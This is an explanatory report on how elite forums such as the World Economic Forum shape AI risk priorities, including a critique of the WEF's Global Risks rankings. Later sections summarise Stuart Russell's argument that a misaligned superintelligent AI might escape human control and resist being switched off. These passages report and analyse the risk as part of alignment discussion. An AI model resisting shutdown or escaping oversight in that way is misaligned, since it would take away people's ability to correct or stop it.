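# How elite transnational forums have shaped which AI risks become policy priorities

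## What elite forums are and how they can influence policy without formal power

An elite forum is a cross-border gathering of selected leaders from business, government or science whose conclusions are not binding. The best known is the World Economic Forum (WEF), which meets every January in the Swiss resort of Davos. These gatherings cannot pass laws or spend taxpayers' money, but admirers and critics alike credit them with agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems decision-makers attend to, as distinct from what they decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a regular subject at these meetings, and governments have begun to act on some of its dangers. It is much harder to establish whether the discussions helped cause government action, and on which dangers.

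In this report, "private forums" are elite forums that non-state bodies run: the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Bilderberg Meeting and the Trilateral Commission. "State forums" are those that governments run, such as the G7, the G20 and the series of AI summits that began in 2023.

### The private forums

Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy in Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum (WEF) in 1971 as the European Management Forum, at first to help European firms catch up with American management methods. Politicians first attended in 1974, and the forum took its present name in 1987. Companies provide most of its funding. The WEF's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) reports a record 973 corporate and other partners, and its *Financial statements* list membership, partnership and registration fees and donations.

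Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche currently co-chair the board of the World Economic Forum (WEF). According to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), the WEF announced on 4 December 2026 that its trustees had voted to offer the post to Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, from the second half of March. She already sits on the board, as do the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization and the chief executives of Accenture, AXA and Salesforce, according to the WEF.

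Close to 3,000 people came to Davos in January 2026. They included 400 political leaders, nearly 65 heads of state and government, and close to 830 chief executives and company chairs, according to the WEF's own count, reported in The Hans India's *WEF 2026 focuses on most challenging issues in world* (2026). Businesspeople are usually the largest group. For their book *Discreet Power*, the anthropologist Christina Garsten and the sociologist Adrienne Sörbom sampled participants at WEF meetings from 2011 to 2013. They found that 41 percent were businesspeople, 16 percent were high-level public officials, 16 percent were from non-governmental organisations, and 13 percent were academics.

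The WEF publishes a great deal, including its yearly Global Risks Report, and broadcasts parts of the Davos programme. Other sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Bilderberg has met since 1954 to foster dialogue between Europe and North America. A steering committee issues the invitations, and private contributions cover the costs. According to Bilderberg Meetings' *Frequently Asked Questions*, there are no votes, resolutions or closing statements. The organisers publish only the location, a list of topics and a list of names, shortly before each meeting. The gathering is small, with 128 participants from 23 countries at the April 2026 meeting in Washington, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Bilderberg Conference*. The Finnish president attended that meeting. Reuters journalist Simon Johnson reported that the list for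 Stockholm in 2025 included the secretary general of NATO and the chief executive of Microsoft. AI was on the 2025 agenda.

David Rockefeller founded the Trilateral Commission in 1973 to connect North America, Western Europe and Japan. Its members are individuals, whereas the WEF's are companies. It had roughly 400 members in 2021, according to doc.surf's *Trilateral Commission*, with a quota for each country. Donors fund it, three regional chairs lead it, and it publishes occasional policy reports. Many members are executives or former officials. The Trilateral Commission's *TC Membership List* from a few years ago includes TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas, a former chief trade negotiator for Mexico, and Ajay Banga, who was then at an investment firm. Banga now runs the World Bank and is a trustee of the WEF.

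### The state forums

The G7 brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, and now the African Union. Neither group is based on a treaty or has a permanent secretariat. A different member chairs each group every year, pays for the meetings and has the most say over the agenda. The meetings produce a communiqué, sometimes with a set of principles or a voluntary code.

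The AI summits work in much the same way, but they invite a broader group that includes AI companies and researchers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

Texts from state forums have no more legal force than a WEF report, but the people who sign them can go home and instruct a ministry. Attending Davos gives no one that power. This makes state forums the most likely way for a private discussion to become public policy.

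### Strength and weakness from the same source

In *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (2003), Jean-Christophe Graz, a political scientist at Lausanne, argued that the obvious method of showing that a private forum had power over a government cannot work. That method tests for relational power, one of two ideas of power he contrasted, which concerns the link between an actor's resources and its control over outcomes. One party has relational power when it gets another to do something. To prove that Davos has it, a researcher would have to trace a position from a conversation inside the club to a formal political decision. But clubs of this kind work through loose and informal channels, so evidence of the steps in between is nearly always missing.

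Structural power is power over the setting in which people make choices, including which options look realistic to them and whose expertise counts. Suppose a finance minister comes home from Davos convinced that AI is mainly a matter of retraining workers. Even if nobody lobbied her, she might have picked up this view by spending four days among people who took it for granted. This is framing, or describing a problem so that certain causes, culprits and remedies seem natural. Claims about structural power are easy to make and hard to refute, and Graz complained that scholars who relied on the concept were vague about how the clubs affect society.

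Graz himself assumed that the participants are powerful and then looked for the limits of that power. He borrowed the idea of a "social myth" from the French thinker Georges Sorel, who saw the general strike as a shared vision that moved workers to act together. In Graz's account, Davos does something similar for executives and politicians. The resort is hard to reach, most guests stay at least three days, and there is little to do besides ski and meet one another. The isolation leads them to feel like a community with a responsibility for the world's future.

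The same isolation keeps the community from carrying out what it agrees on. Public institutions don't have to adopt its conclusions, which no voters have authorised. To achieve anything lasting, participants must go through parliaments, ministries and international bodies, where people who did not take part in the discussions have a say. Graz added that the more influential a club appears, the more people question its right to that influence.

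Graz also described a subtler limit, absorption, which the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called transformism. A club takes up its critics' ideas in a milder form, so it looks open but leaves existing arrangements in place. Graz's example shows how this can fail. As street protests grew, the WEF brought around 30 leaders of non-governmental organisations to Davos in 2001, about one percent of those present. They denounced how the protests were policed and set conditions for coming back. By 2002 most had either received no invitation or declined one. Greenpeace refused after learning that its people could not attend meetings of the task force they nominally belonged to. Successful absorption matters more for the history of AI risk, because a forum can adopt the language of a danger without accepting the remedy its advocates wanted.

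Graz drew on archives and on interviews with about a dozen people from the WEF's early years and around 30 later participants. He also sent a questionnaire to 715 business participants, but the WEF's director general told him to stop contacting its members, and too few replied for statistical analysis. His case therefore rests on its logic and on well-chosen episodes.

He thought the WEF was losing prominence and that disappointed companies might leave, but it had a record number of partners in 2026, even if Swissinfo's *The Davos set in decline* found it in crisis over a scandal about its founder. His distinction between a club and a public institution also seems less clear when the heads of the IMF and the World Bank are WEF trustees. They do not bring their institutions' votes with them, but ideas from the forum can reach those institutions more directly.

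### Selection, secrecy and status

Over four years, Garsten and Sörbom went to WEF events on and off, often without an invitation, and talked to staff, guests, drivers and bartenders. They use the term "discretionary governance" for the discreet practices they found, which follow the organisation's own judgement and escape the usual democratic controls. Their *Discretionary Governance* (2021) identifies selection, secrecy and status as the main components of this governance.

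WEF staff may spend a year checking a candidate's background, credentials and references. They reconsider every invitation for each event, so even regular guests worry about losing their place. In 2012, some 1,500 invited experts met in Dubai to prepare the agenda for the next Davos meeting. The manager who turned two researchers away told them that the president of Mexico had also been turned away. Secrecy lets guests speak freely. Garsten and Sörbom's *Magical formulae for market futures* observes that it also adds to the attraction, since complaints about a secret society make it sound worth joining. Guests gain status by attending, and the WEF's own standing depends on who attends.

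An organisation like the WEF has no mandate, so it has to persuade. Researchers who studied it call its authority fragile because others must keep recognising it. The head of a business association told them in Davos that the WEF was "an idea distributor" and no place for making decisions. It sets out a problem, gathers people around it and hopes that some of them will take it up in organisations that can act. Those who do will have their own reasons, so it is hard to tell how much credit the WEF deserves. An official who brings an idea from Davos into a ministry may have wanted it already and found the WEF's name useful.

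Companies fund the WEF, but Garsten and Sörbom's *His Master's Voice?* questions the common assumption that a corporate-funded body repeats its funders' views. A forum that wants governments to listen has to avoid sounding like a trade association. *Constructing business authority in global governance* argues that companies can gain influence less directly, as ideals that justify business leadership gradually spread and turn business power into authority. It gives two examples from the WEF: multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil society sit beside governments, and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's name for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. If a technology is presented as a revolution that only its makers understand, it seems natural to let them help write the rules.

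The fieldwork provides strong evidence of how the WEF wins attention, but much weaker evidence of what ministers did as a result. Garsten and Sörbom write that ideas from the WEF gain acceptance in the United Nations and the IMF. This is plausible as a general observation, but each particular idea would need its own evidence.

### Talking shop or masters of the world

Moisés Naím, a columnist who had been going to Davos for two decades, argued in *Five Myths About Davos* (2011) that its influence is overstated. He wrote that heads of state go to polish their image or see friends, and that the assembled experts had failed to foresee the fall of the Soviet Union, the financial crises of the 1990s and the Great Recession. The mood at Davos, in his view, "does not drive the elite consensus, but merely reflects it". He granted that some notable events had taken place there, such as the 1988 declaration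 by Greece and Turkey that reduced the danger of war, but doubted that anyone could tell which of them would have happened elsewhere anyway. Some of Garsten and Sörbom's own material supports him. For example, one academic at the Dubai meeting said he never knew what, if anything, it achieved.

On the other side, *Le Monde diplomatique* called Davos the meeting place of the "masters of the world", and the political economist Kees van der Pijl saw in the WEF "a true International of capital". Graz noticed that people close to the WEF play down its power and opponents play it up. Naím, a regular guest, fits the pattern. The critics' better evidence concerns the WEF's composition. *Who does the World Economic Forum really represent?*, from the Transnational Institute, a left-leaning research group, examined the economic interests of the board in 2016, and anyone can do the same for the current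 board. A body in which companies provide the funding and hold the most seats will probably find some problems more pressing than others, even if nobody gives orders.

Stephen Gill, a critic of elite forums who studied the Trilateral Commission, saw them as places where powerful people get to know and influence each other. He rejected the idea of "shadow governments of plutocrats". Conspiracy theories assume that such groups secretly make decisions that governments then carry out, and they treat the lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. Garsten told Johnson that the idea of Bilderberg as a secret world government was "very much exaggerated", but added that the real impact of such groups is hard to judge.

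Forum participants also do not form a single bloc. In *The Making of a Global Elite*, Ojala (2017) studied how the *Financial Times* covered Davos from 2001 to 2011. He concluded that forums and business media help elites form common ideas and goals, but that those elites were increasingly divided by the 2010s. He also warned against sweeping claims that dismiss the nation-state. Taken together, the research supports describing forums as "talking shops", but they still matter because people with the power to act decide what is worth their time by talking.

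### Which AI risks

"AI risk" covers dangers with different victims, culprits and remedies, and a forum can promote one while neglecting another. Seven of them recur in the forums' texts and in government policy:

- **Job loss:** AI does work that people now do for pay, faster than they can find other work.
- **Disinformation:** people use AI to produce and spread false or misleading content on purpose.
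- **Bias and rights abuses:** AI systems treat groups unfairly, or help officials and companies to violate privacy and other rights.
- **Misuse:** people deliberately do harm with AI, for instance through cyberattacks or help in making weapons. (Disinformation would fit too, but forums usually treat it separately.)
- **Military use:** armed forces rely on AI in war, including in weapons that select targets without a human decision.
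- **Concentration of power:** a few companies, states or individuals gain lasting control over others through their hold on AI.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether suddenly or by degrees.

### How far an idea has got, and who moved it

Forums mention many topics, so a mention alone proves little. This report uses its own five-step scale of uptake, not one from the literature.

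1. A forum names the risk in a text.
2. The forum gives it a standing place, such as a permanent working group or a regular entry in a yearly report.
3. Governments name it in an intergovernmental text.
4. A public body with its own funding works on it.
5. A law makes dealing with it a duty.

The steps measure how firmly institutions have adopted an idea, not how serious the danger is or whether the law works. An idea may also skip steps. One that first appears in a government text, at step three, did not need a private forum to get there.

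One example is the "digital divide", the gap between rich and poor countries in access to computers and the internet. By 2000 the WEF had written about it and set up a Digital Divide Task Force, which took the idea to step two. The task force presented a draft proposal to that year's G8 summit in Okinawa (the G7 was called the G8 while Russia belonged to it). The idea reached step three when the leaders adopted a charter on the "global information society" that promised to close the divide. They also created their own task force of officials, companies and non-profit groups, but it was temporary and had no permanent budget, so it is doubtful that the idea reached step four. The charter imposed no legal duty on anyone.

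Graz called this episode the WEF's "self-proclaimed flagship", and "self-proclaimed" is accurate. The scale shows that the idea advanced, but not who advanced it. A claim that a forum caused a policy requires evidence that the forum held the idea before the government committed itself, and that some route connected the two, such as a document that changed hands or a person who worked on both texts. Political scientists call this kind of requirement a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, though passing does not prove it. The WEF's draft passes because it reached the summit before the leaders signed.

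Stronger evidence would be hard to explain any other way. The government text might repeat a phrase or an odd classification that had appeared only in the forum's paper. Officials might testify that the paper changed their plans, preferably when they had reason to claim the credit themselves. After the contact, drafts might have changed in the direction the forum wanted. It also helps to look at risks that a forum pushed and governments ignored, or that governments took up while the forum was silent, because counting only the successes overstates the forum's influence.

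If the forum was only echoing an idea, its text follows a news event or a government announcement, or the same outside experts advised both the forum and the government. The forum may still have spread the idea or made it more respectable, which is a real but smaller effect. Settling the Okinawa case would require comparing the WEF's draft, the charter and whatever Japan, as host, had prepared before the draft arrived. Without that comparison, the digital divide stays at step three, and the WEF's part in getting it there is possible but unproven.

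## How the World Economic Forum ranks AI among global risks

The best-known part of the WEF's yearly Global Risks Report ranks dangers by severity, based on the opinions of selected experts and leaders in the WEF's Global Risks Perception Survey. The survey has listed AI as a separate item since the 2024 edition, so AI has reached step two on the scale of uptake, a standing place in a forum's work. How much that place matters depends on how the WEF compiles the ranking.

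### From answers to ranks

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of the WEF's own network, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The WEF received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302. It excluded responses from people who answered only questions about themselves or finished in under two minutes, as well as apparent duplicates. Of the remaining respondents, 38 percent worked in business, 24 percent in academia, 13 percent in civil society, and 10 percent each in government and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America.

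The WEF defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It gave respondents a list of 33 economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. One of the technological risks is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". This covers any negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies.

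For the severity ranking, respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. In all, 1,105 people rated at least one risk. The WEF ranked the risks by their unweighted average scores, so an AI researcher's score for AI counts as much as a banker's. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the WEF counted the votes.

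The WEF also runs an Executive Opinion Survey, whose answers don't count toward AI's global rank. It reached over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies between March and June 2025. From a list of 34 risks, they chose the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. The WEF publishes each country's top five. Belgian executives put AI fifth, for example, but recession, inflation and unemployment lead many more of the lists.

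### AI's place in the 2026 edition

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked AI 30th out of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten. Four percent of respondents picked AI as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026, placing it 8th. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning states' use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other, came first with 18 percent. Respondents were less pessimistic about technology as a whole. Thirty-two percent expected a calm or stable outlook for technological risks over two years, and 18 percent expected one over ten. All these answers were more than a year old by December 2026.

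The WEF described AI as the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time", which is easy to misread as a rise since the previous edition. The rise is the 25-place gap between AI's 2026 rankings for the next two years (30th) and the next ten (5th), both based on scores the same people gave in the same weeks. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, AI moved only from 31st to 30th in the two-year ranking and from 6th to 5th in the ten-year ranking. Invezz's *10 threats that could disrupt world economy next* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI's adverse outcomes "climb sharply in the 10-year ranking".

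The gap between the two horizons was also 25 places in the 2025 edition. BRINK's *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* reported a similar pattern in the 2023 edition, when AI was not yet listed separately. "Frontier technologies", which then included AI, had the largest percentage increase in severity between the two horizons, at 35.9 percent.

Even a comparison between editions can mislead, because a rank also depends on the scores of all the other risks. Suppose a survey covers three risks, and AI scores exactly 4.8 in both years:

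| Risk (invented figures) | Score, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Rank, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water shortages | 5.0 | 1st | 4.6 | 3rd |
| Debt | 4.9 | 2nd | 4.7 | 2nd |
| AI | 4.8 | 3rd | 4.8 | 1st |

AI can rise in the ranking even if respondents are, on average, no more worried about it, and this may have happened in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) ranked natural resource shortages 4th among risks over the next ten years, disinformation 5th and AI 6th. A year later, natural resource shortages had dropped to 6th, disinformation and AI had each moved up one place, and the top three risks had kept their positions. AI could therefore have reached 5th place without any change in its own score.

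The average scores are also close together. On the WEF's 2026 chart, all 33 risks fall between about 2.5 and 5.5 for the two-year outlook and between about 3.5 and 6 for the ten-year outlook, so neighbouring risks differ by less than a tenth of a point on average. With around 1,100 people giving scores, a move of one or two places in the ranking could easily be noise.

### The ranks since 2023

Rankings are hard to compare over longer periods because the list of risks has changed. In 2006, the technological risks included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields, according to the World Economic Forum's review of the report's first 20 editions. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) introduced the current set of time horizons, so it is the earliest edition that can be compared directly with later ones.

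| Edition | AI's category | AI over two years | AI over ten years | AI as likeliest crisis of the year | Disinformation, two years / ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One example within "frontier technologies" | 32nd of 32 (whole category) | Between 11th and 26th (whole category) | Not an option | Outside the top ten / outside the top ten |
| 2024 | Its own | 29th of 34 | 6th | Not an option | 1st / 5th |
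| 2025 | Its own | 31st of 33 | 6th | 13th (2%) | 1st / 5th |
| 2026 | Its own | 30th of 33 | 5th | 8th (4%) | 2nd / 4th |

In 2023 the World Economic Forum (WEF) grouped AI with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse as "frontier technologies", which came last in its two-year ranking. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (WEF, 2024) listed AI separately. AI ranked 6th over ten years, while the remaining frontier technologies ranked 24th. Respondents evidently saw AI as the most serious risk in the original group. It is harder to tell how much their concern had grown, because the change in categories coincided with new events, including OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT eight weeks after the survey for the 2023 edition closed.

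The question about the coming year changed even more. For 2024, respondents could choose up to five risks from a list of 20, which included AI-generated disinformation but not AI in general. For 2025, they could choose only one, from the full list. AI's 8th place in 2026 can therefore be compared only with its 2025 result, 13th place with 2 percent. That 2 percent counts only respondents who chose AI as the likeliest crisis, and those who chose another, such as war, may also have expected plenty of harm from AI. FM magazine's *Misinformation seen as a growing global risk* nevertheless presented the figure as the share of respondents who expected AI to lead to adverse outcomes in 2025.

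"Technological power concentration" ranked 12th over both time horizons in the 2024 edition. The following year, the WEF merged it into an economic risk about control of strategic resources, including minerals. Since then, readers have not been able to tell from the ranking whether respondents fear concentrated control of AI or of mining.

### Disinformation in first place

The World Economic Forum added "misinformation and disinformation" to its global risks survey in 2022. The risk ranked outside the top ten for both the two-year and ten-year outlooks in *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), then came first in the two-year ranking in 2024. It stayed first in 2025 and fell to second in 2026, behind geoeconomic confrontation.

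In *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), the WEF warned that false content could disrupt elections, set off unrest and deepen distrust of the media and governments. Almost three billion people were due to vote in the next two years, and generative AI had made it easy to produce fake videos, cloned voices and counterfeit websites. Some 53 percent of respondents named AI-generated disinformation among the most likely crises of 2024, second only to extreme weather.

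It is doubtful that false information deserved first place, even by the WEF's own criteria. Respondents were meant to consider the impact on populations, the economy and the environment, yet they ranked it above armed conflict between states, which came 5th, in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Disinformation does much of its damage by making other problems worse, such as riots or epidemics. This arguably justifies a high rank, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) similarly described false information as amplifying the other leading risks. But it also means that respondents may count the same deaths under both disinformation and the violence it helped to start.

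The WEF's definition of this risk covers only false information that shifts public opinion "towards distrust in facts and authority", so senior officials and executives who rate it are partly rating a threat to their own standing. But the WEF also warned that governments could use the fight against disinformation to control what people read.

Settling the dispute would take evidence of how many votes, lives or livelihoods false content had changed, which more surveys of this kind can't provide. In 2025 the WEF noted that concern had stayed high after a year of major elections, but this describes respondents' opinions rather than what happened in the elections. Their alarm was understandable in late 2023, when powerful new tools had appeared and many elections were approaching, but it didn't come from a careful comparison with war or disease.

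### One AI category, seven AI risks

Six of the seven AI risks this report follows also fit naturally under another entry in the WEF's list. The table matches each to its nearest entry and gives the 2026 ranks.

| AI risk | Nearest other entry in the survey | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13th | 14th |
| Disinformation | Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
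| Bias and rights abuses | Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms | 8th | 16th |
| Misuse | Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Military use | State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
| Concentration of power | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15th | 11th |
| Loss of control | None | – | – |

The matches are rough, but the WEF's definitions make some of them explicit. Unemployment, for instance, includes people who lose work to automation. A respondent who fears AI-written malware can express that fear under AI, cyber insecurity or both. The WEF acknowledged this overlap when it explained AI's 30th place, saying that respondents may see the danger as distant or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. If AI's harms seem distant, leaders have little reason to hurry, but if respondents counted them under other risks, concern about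 AI over the next two years could be much higher than 30th place suggests.

Loss of control is the only one of the seven risks that fits no other category in the survey. But the AI category is so broad that respondents may have had almost anything in mind, so AI's 5th place in the ten-year ranking is far from proof that world leaders fear losing control of it. The chapters on AI in each edition give a better idea of what the WEF itself had in mind.

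### Severity, probability and who gets asked

Readers often mistake the severity ranking for a ranking of likelihood. Even the insurer Zurich, which helped produce the report, did so in *Global Risks Report 2024 Disinformation environmental threats rise to the top* (2024), which described disinformation as the risk "most likely to have an impact on the world in the next two years".

The WEF's phrase "likely impact" could mean how severe an event would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect given its probability. Respondents seem to take probability into account. In 2026 they ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and hazards 28th over a two-year horizon, below inflation at 21st, which would be very odd if they had considered only severity.

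A respondent who thinks AI has a small chance of escaping human control within ten years, with irreversible results, could honestly answer 7 because the outcome would be terrible, or 2 because it probably won't happen. An average of such answers has no clear meaning. It also hides disagreement, since AI scores 4 whether everyone answers 4 or half answer 1 and half answer 7. Because the scale stops at 7, a global depression and human extinction can get the same score.

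The rankings also depend on who responds. Respondents belong to the WEF's network and choose to take part, so the results don't represent leaders or experts in general. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the private sector's share of respondents fell from 48 to 38 percent, while the share of academics rose from 19 to 24 percent. Because every respondent has equal weight, a change in who answers can move a risk up or down even if nobody has changed their mind. Only 124 of the 1,302 respondents in 2026 came from government, the group whose attention matters most for policy.

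### The record on past shocks

The survey has a poor record of flagging wars. In the preface to the 2023 edition, the WEF admitted that few would have anticipated how much instability the war in Ukraine was about to cause. Respondents to that edition answered in autumn 2022, after the war had begun, but still left armed conflict between states out of their top ten risks for the next two years. In the 2025 edition, 23 percent of respondents chose armed conflict as the most likely crisis of the year, more than chose any other risk. The WEF acknowledged that armed conflict "was overlooked as a leading two-year risk two years ago".

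Other rankings also seem to follow the news. Bursting asset bubbles ranked near the top during and just after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. The WEF is sometimes too quick to explain such movements. It suggested that the Syrian civil war helped move armed conflict from 24th in 2010 to 7th in 2011, but the war began in March 2011, after that year's report had come out in January.

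If respondents mostly react to recent events, AI will probably climb the two-year ranking after a serious accident or attack. In that case, its low ranking beforehand would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

The WEF responds to complaints about its record by saying that it isn't forecasting. The preface to the 2026 edition states that the report "does not offer predictions" and that it describes possible futures so that people can prevent or manage them. This is a fair defense of the severity ranking, since a warning can succeed by leading people to prevent what it describes. It is a weaker defense of the vote on the coming year, in which the WEF asks respondents which crisis is "most likely". The preface also gives the report the task of "focusing global leaders on addressing emerging challenges". That is agenda-setting, and the order of the list matters for that purpose even if it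 isn't a forecast.

A high rank doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy. For the 2024 edition, the WEF also asked which approaches had the most potential to reduce the most severe risks. AI was not among the ten risks for which respondents most often chose global treaties, although "frontier technologies" was.

The World Economic Forum first ranked AI separately in January 2024, two months after the Bletchley Park summit. That ranking therefore cannot have caused the summit, though it may have helped keep AI on leaders' minds afterwards.

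## How the Forum's reports have described the dangers of AI

The chapters of the Global Risks Report are more specific about AI than its survey. As early as 2015, the WEF published a clear account of how people could lose control of AI. It then gave more space to other dangers, before calling loss of control "the ultimate threat" in 2026. Its advice to leaders that year was still mostly about jobs, education and public awareness.

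### Misaligned goals in 2015

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* has a long section on emerging technologies, with boxes on synthetic biology, AI and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The Forum warned that nobody can fully assess the risks of such technologies in a laboratory, and that some "could be existential – that is, endangering the future of human life". An endnote cites an essay on superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on the subject was published in 2014.

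Bernhard Petermeier of the WEF wrote the box on AI with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook. They cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and much smarter systems years or decades later. Russell thought the core problem was alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. He and Petermeier thought a machine that advanced was unlikely to suddenly become conscious and malicious, as in films.

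In this argument, people build a system that is smarter than they are and give it a goal that differs slightly from what they meant. Even without any hostility toward people, the system uses every resource it can get to reach that goal. People may then be unable to stop it, "any more than chimpanzees can stop humans from doing what they want".

Petermeier and Russell also covered nearer dangers, including autonomous weapons, accidents with self-driving cars, and trading programs that make millions of decisions before a human can react. They were gloomier about jobs than the WEF usually is. Earlier technologies had created new kinds of work, but this time unemployment might be permanent, because AI could also be better than people at the new jobs.

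The WEF's advice in 2015 was mostly general. It called for flexible rules and for dialogue between regulators, scientists and the public. One more pointed remark, from an interview with Russell, was that international agreements had taken 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical ones, so it was "never too early to start discussions". The WEF also worried that if governments left gaps in the rules, "religious movements and action groups" might gain influence and stifle innovation. It wanted to include the public through "carefully-managed communication strategies".

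People who already considered misaligned AI dangerous helped to produce the report, so it doesn't show that the Davos elite had come to fear misaligned AI by 2015. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sat on the advisory board and wrote the box on synthetic biology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), belonged to an expert council that the WEF thanked for contributing. The WEF also interviewed the astronomer Martin Rees, another CSER co-founder. CSER welcomed the report and said that the text on AI reinforced the message of two of its advisers, Bostrom and Russell.

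A small research community had therefore got its idea into an elite forum's report, which is step one on the scale of uptake. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister and later president of the European Commission, was on the same advisory board as Sandberg, but nothing in the report shows that she took any interest in the box on AI.

### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

A year later, in 2016, the WEF began to describe technological change as a "fourth industrial revolution". Klaus Schwab published a book called *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* and made the idea the theme of that year's Davos meeting. In his account, steam power mechanised production in the first revolution, electricity made mass production possible in the second, and electronics and computers automated production in the third. Schwab thought the fourth, which blends digital, physical and biological technologies,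 differed from the third in its speed, breadth and effect on whole systems, from companies to governments. His account includes AI as one of many technologies, alongside robots, gene editing and new materials.

If a revolution is already under way, leaders' main task is to keep up with it, whereas Russell had asked whether people would be able to control something they had not yet built. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) contains many examples of this framing. It says that carmakers need to plan for a world in which fewer people own cars, insurers must prepare for "plummeting demand for car insurance", and society has to ensure that its "critical social infrastructure keeps pace". It also says that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot".

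The revolution is often the grammatical subject of these sentences. It "is shaking up" infrastructure and "is moving electricity networks" away from large central plants. The companies that sell the new equipment and the governments that subsidise it appear less often, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody had decided on these changes.

Schwab denied that technology was an outside force beyond human control, and he urged leaders to shape it. His critics thought the idea of a fourth industrial revolution had the opposite effect. In 2020 Kasper Schiølin, who studies the place of science and technology in society, criticised it as "future essentialism", meaning talk of a fixed and inevitable future that rewards those who prepare for it and punishes those who don't. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin had objected in 2016 that the changes Schwab described were a continuation of the digital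 revolution, not a fourth one. Schiølin's objection matters more for AI risk, because leaders who regard a technology as inevitable are unlikely to ask whether a company should build it at all.

The WEF's reports contain good evidence that the course of a technology is not inevitable. The 2015 edition mentions the worldwide prohibition on human cloning. The 2017 edition describes biotechnology as highly regulated, with an American federal framework from 1986 and a global convention from 1992. In these cases governments decided what people could do with a powerful technology. Many respondents to the WEF's survey for the 2017 edition seem to have wanted something similar for AI. More than 40 percent named AI and robotics among the three emerging technologies, from a list of 12, that most needed better governance.

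### Narrow and general AI in 2017

The 2017 edition was the first after 2015 to examine AI at length, in a chapter by Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck of the WEF. They divided AI into two kinds. Narrow AI solves specific problems, such as trading stocks or keeping a car in its lane, and included all AI that existed at the time. General AI would match human abilities in every area. They linked only general AI to the existential danger that "some serious thinkers" feared, a superintelligence with goals incompatible with human survival. They concluded that superintelligent systems "remain, for now, only a theoretical threat".

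This was a fair description of AI in 2017, and Davis and Philbeck added that it might be "morally obligatory" to think about the worst scenarios anyway. But the division made the problem look simpler than it was. They warned that narrow systems could also end up "outside the control of humans" as their uses multiplied, and gave the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015 as examples of unforeseen effects. They also defined general AI as the equivalent of "human-level awareness", although Russell's argument doesn't depend on awareness. People who think AI must be conscious to be dangerous will probably expect the danger later than people who think competence is enough.

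Russell contributed his own box, which went further than the 2015 one by proposing a solution. He called the difficulty the "King Midas" problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and a method for achieving it. Russell suggested instead that the machine's objective should be to satisfy what people really want, without specifying what that is. The machine would have to learn this gradually by watching how people behave.

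The uncertainty makes this safer. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since that can only prevent it from succeeding. If it is unsure, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood something, so it has a reason to let the person go ahead. Russell admitted that people's wishes are hard to infer because people are irrational and inconsistent and want different things. He hoped the market would help, since robots that "cook the cat for the family dinner" would not sell.

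Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote a second box, on autonomous weapons. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Some of its moves puzzled observers because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. A weapon with the same logic would not distinguish between killing one adversary and killing 1,000, which would violate the rule of proportionality in the law of war. He also expected swarms of such weapons to overwhelm defences, which would give an advantage to whoever attacked first. He thought it might already be too late to prohibit them, but he urged governments to treat the matter with "utmost urgency".

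Rickli's weapon, like Russell's superintelligence, pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about. But the weapon is narrow AI, which Davis and Philbeck had classed as less alarming. Together, the two boxes suggest that misalignment is a matter of degree and can kill people well before anyone builds a general intelligence.

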